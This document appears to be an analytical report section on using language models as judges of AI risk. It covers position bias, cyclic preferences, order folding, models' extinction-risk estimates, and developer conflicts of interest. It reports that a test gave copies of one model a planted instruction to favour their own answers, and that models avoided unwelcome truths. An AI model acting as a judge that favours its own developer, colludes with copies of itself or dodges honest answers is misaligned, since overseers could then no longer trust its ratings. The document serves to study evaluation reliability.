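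Seed questions have another limit, specific to people who judge their own employer's product. An engineer who wants the model released has no reason to skew her prediction of a coding score, but she may have a reason to skew her answer to the question that decides the release. Her seed answers can show that she understands the model and knows how uncertain she is, but not that she will be equally frank about its risk.

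## When an AI model does the judging

A company that doubts whether its engineers will be frank could ask an AI model to rate the risk instead. A language model can answer thousands of questions in a day and has no financial stake in the company. However, models also react to question order and give cyclic answers, and a developer's own model is not independent of the developer.

### Raters and simulated experts

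In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings behind these figures.

The February figure provides a partial check, if models rated both months in the same way. Any human-led work wrongly labelled as led by Claude would count towards February's share, which was below 1%, so the model mislabelled no more than about 1% of human-led work that month. At that rate, such mistakes would explain less than one of August's 26 percentage points. But August's work may have been harder to classify, because it is harder to tell who is leading when Claude does most of a project and a person approves each step. People could measure the error by rating a random sample of August's work themselves, without seeing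 the model's answers.

Risk modellers have tried using AI models as judges because human experts are slow to consult. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, but ran their Delphi study with human experts on only one. To produce more estimates, they used simulated experts, which are language models instructed to answer as particular kinds of specialist. One human expert then checked all the simulated estimates of AI's effect for implausible values.

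The simulated experts' probabilities were close to those of the nine human experts, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower. Their estimates of total risk were also lower, and the gap grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. They expressed less uncertainty, especially about the most capable AI. Nobody knows which group was more accurate, and human experts have both overestimated and underestimated AI's effects. But a company that replaced its panel with simulated experts would have got lower and more confident estimates for the models it most needs to assess.

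### Measuring position bias and cycles

Researchers who use models as judges call an order effect within a pair *position bias*. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, measured it in five small models that judged which of two answers better fitted a written set of values. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could not declare a tie. The main measures are simple proportions:

position bias = pairs where the judge picks the same position both times / all pairs

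cycle rate = groups of three answers that form a cycle / all groups of three

Chang and colleagues compared two procedures. In the first, the judge discussed both answers and chose between them in a single step. In the second, it assessed each answer separately before comparing them.

| Judge | Position bias, single step | Position bias, separate steps | Cycles, single step | Cycles, separate steps |
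|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 42% | 28% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21% | 15% | 5% | 3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 15% | 7% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 45% | 27% | 15% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 19% | 7% | 3% |

Assessing the answers separately reduced both problems in every judge. The fall in cycles fits Tversky's suggestion that people are more consistent when they form an overall opinion of each option first. But separate assessment also changed which position some judges favoured. GPT-4o mini leaned towards the second answer in the single-step version and towards the first when it assessed the answers separately, while Claude 3.5 Haiku did the opposite.

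Larger models can have strong position biases too. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models two sets of forced choices. In one, each model was given 900 pairs of questions, mostly from the website Quora, and had to answer the question it picked. In the other, it was given 720 pairs of professional tasks from the GDPval benchmark and had to begin the task it picked.

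With two equally attractive GDPval tasks, Llama 3.3 70B would pick the first at odds of 257 to 1. Models that can reason before answering had smaller biases on these tasks, averaging about 1.8 to 1, against 11 to 1 for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second option by about 5 to 1 on Quora questions and the first by about 3 to 1 on GDPval tasks. A company therefore can't measure a judge's position bias on one questionnaire and use the result to correct another.

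More capable models gave fewer cyclic answers on the Quora questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the cycle rate. Position bias may account for part of this. When the order of each pair is random, a judge that always picks the first option produces as many cycles as one that chooses at random. When Wang, Lobanova and colleagues removed the six models with position biases of about 3 to 1 or more, the correlation weakened to −0.60. The rank correlation weakened from −0.65 to −0.43, a value that chance could explain. On the GDPval tasks, removing seven such models left a correlation of −0.25, which chance could also explain.

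Wang, Lobanova and colleagues consider the full results more representative, because cyclic choices are incoherent whatever causes them. But the cause matters to a company choosing a judge, because showing each pair in both orders can deal only with cycles caused by position.

### What it means when a model always picks "A"

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that position bias can express indifference. They gave 23 models forced choices between possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot, and usually asked each question ten times in each order. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triads were circular. But when a model had no firm preference, it often gave the same letter whichever option came first. GPT-4o tended to answer "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B".

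In one example, GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" in both orders. In both orders, it picked the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. It answered "A" regardless of order only between those two sums, where a person might also be undecided.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether averaging a model's answers over the two orders, which turns "always A" into an even split, helps to predict its other choices. They fitted Thurstone's model to some of each AI model's choices and used it to predict the ones they had held back. Across a wide range of AI models, averaging made the predictions markedly more accurate.

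The car example is better evidence of indifference than the prediction test because it shows that GPT-4o's answers depended on the options and changed in a sensible direction. The prediction test shows that a constant letter contains little information about the options, but that could also happen if the model couldn't tell the options apart.

That difference hardly matters for money and cars, where there is no correct answer, but it does matter under the EU Code. A tie with the reference model counts in a new model's favour, while a judge's inability to tell the two models apart does not, even though both give a 50–50 average.

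Averaging can also hide a real preference if the position bias is strong. Suppose that, without position bias, a judge would call C riskier than B 75% of the time, or at odds of 3 to 1.

| Odds of picking the first of two equal options | Picks C when C comes first | Picks C when C comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 86% | 60% | 73% |
| 257 to 1, like Llama 3.3 70B | 99.9% | 1.2% | 50.5% |

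The average over both orders is close to the true 75% under the mild bias, but under the strong bias it makes the judge look indifferent. If the company asked the strongly biased judge the question ten times in each order, there would be an 88% chance that it picked the option listed first all twenty times. Adding an order term to the Bradley-Terry model would correct for the bias in theory, but the company would need far more answers to detect the preference.

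An organiser can test the indifference explanation by changing one option, as Mazeika and colleagues did with the money. For example, she could add invented incidents to C's record until the judge calls C riskier in both orders. If one minor incident is enough, the judge probably treated the two models as about equally risky. If it still answers "A" after ten serious incidents, it isn't using the evidence. She could also offer "equally risky" and "cannot tell" as separate answers, and include some pairs where she already knows which model behaves worse.

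### Order folding

Order folding is an alternative to averaging that keeps unstable answers separate. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used it in *What Proves You Wrong* to compare research proposals by four AI models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written none of the proposals, judged 1,200 pairs in both orders. A pair counted as stable if Gemini picked the same proposal both times, and as order-sensitive if it picked different proposals or declared a tie in either order. The ranking used only the 950 stable pairs and left out the 250 order-sensitive ones.

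Wang, Yuan and colleagues object to averaging because it hides which comparisons the judge couldn't settle. That information can help show how closely matched two models are. When GPT-5.2 competed against DeepSeek-V3.2, only 16 of 200 pairs were order-sensitive, and GPT-5.2 won 180 of the other 184. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much closer rival, 72 of 200 pairs were order-sensitive.

Leaving out these pairs makes close competitors look further apart. GPT-5.2 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 90 of 128 stable pairs, or 70%. If the 72 order-sensitive pairs count as half a win each, GPT-5.2's share falls to 63%. Wang, Yuan and colleagues found that counting all 250 order-sensitive pairs as ties left the ranking unchanged. Even when they assigned these pairs in the least favourable way, the same two models stayed ahead of the other two, though the order within each group could change. A company could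 likewise publish the number of order-sensitive pairs and check whether they could reverse its decision.

Stable answers can still be wrong. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, treats reversals as mistakes rather than as signs of indifference. If a judge errs with probability e in each comparison, whatever the order, reversals are as common as in Birnbaum's calculation for people, and both answers are wrong with probability e². The number of hidden errors depends heavily on how the judge behaves when it can't tell two items apart. Suppose that all 250 order-sensitive pairs were reversals and that every pair had a correct answer:

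| What causes the reversals | Wrong answers among the 950 stable pairs |
|---|---|
| The judge picks the same position whenever it can't tell | 0 |
| The judge errs with the same probability in every comparison | About 17 |
| The judge guesses at random on 500 pairs and is right on the rest | About 125 |

In the last row, half of the 500 guessed pairs produce a reversal. The other 250 look stable by luck, and half of those are wrong. Folding therefore works best with a judge whose position bias is consistent, because every pair it is unsure about produces a reversal. A company can find out which kind of judge it has by repeating each question in the same order, since a judge that guesses will often change its answer and one that follows position will not.

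Li tested six language models on five kinds of text and found that their error rates were generally similar whether the better text came first or second, which suggests that the mistakes were random. But in EigenBench most judges clearly favoured one position, so a company has to test the judge it uses on the kind of question it will ask.

### Several orderings in one model

Some cycles remain even when the order and wording stay the same. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven models four tasks with 50 items each. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The researchers used four wordings, both orders and random labels. When they analysed each wording and order separately, every model violated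 strong stochastic transitivity on every task by more than chance would explain.

They propose that a model contains several consistent rankings and that each answer comes from one of them. The combined answers can then form a cycle, just as the combined votes of three engineers with different rankings can. To test this, they fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry rankings and used it to predict the answers to held-back pairs. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains for half-lives and the runaway car.

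Their test does not rule out every explanation based on a single ranking, because it assumes that all items' scores vary equally. The model that Mazeika and colleagues used lets the variability differ between items. Suppose items A, B and C have average scores of 3, 2 and 1, and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 4. A then beats B 92% of the time but C only 69%, which violates strong stochastic transitivity even though there is only one ranking.

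However, Chawla and colleagues found some cycles of majority choices, which unequal variability cannot produce. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

Several rankings from one model don't always reflect several points of view. Denver is the 19th largest American city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it third in two of its estimated rankings and 41st in the main one. This looks like factual confusion. A model's cyclic answers about risk could come from the same kind of confusion or from different values, such as how much weight to give a rare disaster. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent evidence that the separate rankings exist inside the models. A company could look for the cause by asking the model about each kind of risk separately,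 as it would with an engineer.

### The extinction question put to 241 models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the general extinction question from the AI Impacts survey, word for word. Each model answered five times at every available reasoning setting. It gave a probability, a 90% interval and a short explanation, and chose the most likely cause from four options.

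| | AI researchers, 2023 | Language models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |

The comparison slightly exaggerates how much the models agreed, because each model's figure is an average of five answers, while each researcher answered once. Kauk's reliability figures suggest that the standard deviation of the models' single answers would be about 6 points, still only a quarter of the standard deviation among the researchers.

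On average, 88% of a model's answers gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. Estimates rose with the model's price, from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Price is a rough guide to capability, so more capable models may judge the risk to be higher, but they may also have learned more from what people have written about AI. More reasoning hardly changed the estimates, though the maximum setting raised the upper end of the interval by 2.7 points.

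About 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, so the models may be repeating published human estimates, including those from the survey where Kauk got the question. Kauk also used only one English wording, so the study doesn't show whether the models would agree on a different number if the question were worded differently. Asking for odds as "1 in X" would be a useful test, because that format greatly lowered the public's estimates.

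### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

Agreement is most convincing when people reach the same answer from separate evidence. Language models learn from much of the same text, and their developers train them in similar ways, so they can share a mistake. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, averaging n judges is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

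If the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.1, the 241 models would be equivalent to about ten independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to two, and adding a thousand more would hardly help. Nobody knows the real correlation for extinction risk, because the errors can't be calculated without knowing the correct answer.

Close agreement between models may also mean that each gives something like an average of human opinion. EigenBench hints at this. Eight models and seven people judged the same models' values, and the paper reports that a person's scores were as far from a model's as from another person's, at 0.313 on its measure. But the figure for people includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those zeros, the average distance between two people is about 0.37, so people were closer to the models than to one another.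 A company that surveyed several models instead of its staff might miss the unusual opinions that a survey is meant to find.

Giving one model several expert roles doesn't solve the problem, because all the roles draw on the same training, and telling a model to answer as a virologist doesn't give it a virologist's laboratory experience. Roles can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. In a test of five models with five roles each, the role explained 79% of the variation in EigenBench scores and the model explained 21%.

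### When the judge comes from the same developer

When a developer uses its own model to rate its work, the conflict of interest that affects its staff remains. The model has no career to protect, but the company trained it, writes the rating instructions, picks the examples and decides whether to publish. Employees might keep adjusting the instructions until the ratings look reasonable to them, which would let their own opinions influence the result even without any intent to deceive.

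The conflict could push the ratings in either direction. A high figure for the research that Claude leads makes the model look impressive, but it also suggests that Anthropic is closer to a dangerous threshold. An outsider can't correct for the bias without knowing which of these effects is stronger.

A model may also favour answers that resemble its own. To avoid this, Wang, Yuan and colleagues chose a judge that had written none of the proposals. They then repeated all the comparisons with a second judge, from a developer that had made neither the first judge nor any of the competing models. The two judges agreed on 86.1% of the stable comparisons and produced the same ranking.

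Chang and colleagues tested an extreme form of favouritism by telling copies of one model to use the word "plebeian" in their answers and to prefer any answer that contained it. As they added copies to a group of three ordinary judges, the copies' scores rose quickly. No ordinary rating system would contain such an instruction, but models from one developer may share a recognisable style that has a similar, weaker effect.

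There is also some evidence that models avoid unwelcome truths. In the Quora experiment, they strongly preferred not to answer questions where an honest reply would displease the person asking, though this result doesn't show whether the answers they gave were honest. A company could check for such a tendency by giving the model the same research records twice, once under the company's name and once under a competitor's. Different ratings would show that the model is reacting to the name. But even if the ratings match, the model may recognise its developer's work from the style, so an outside organisation should repeat the ratings with another developer's model and have people rate a sample.
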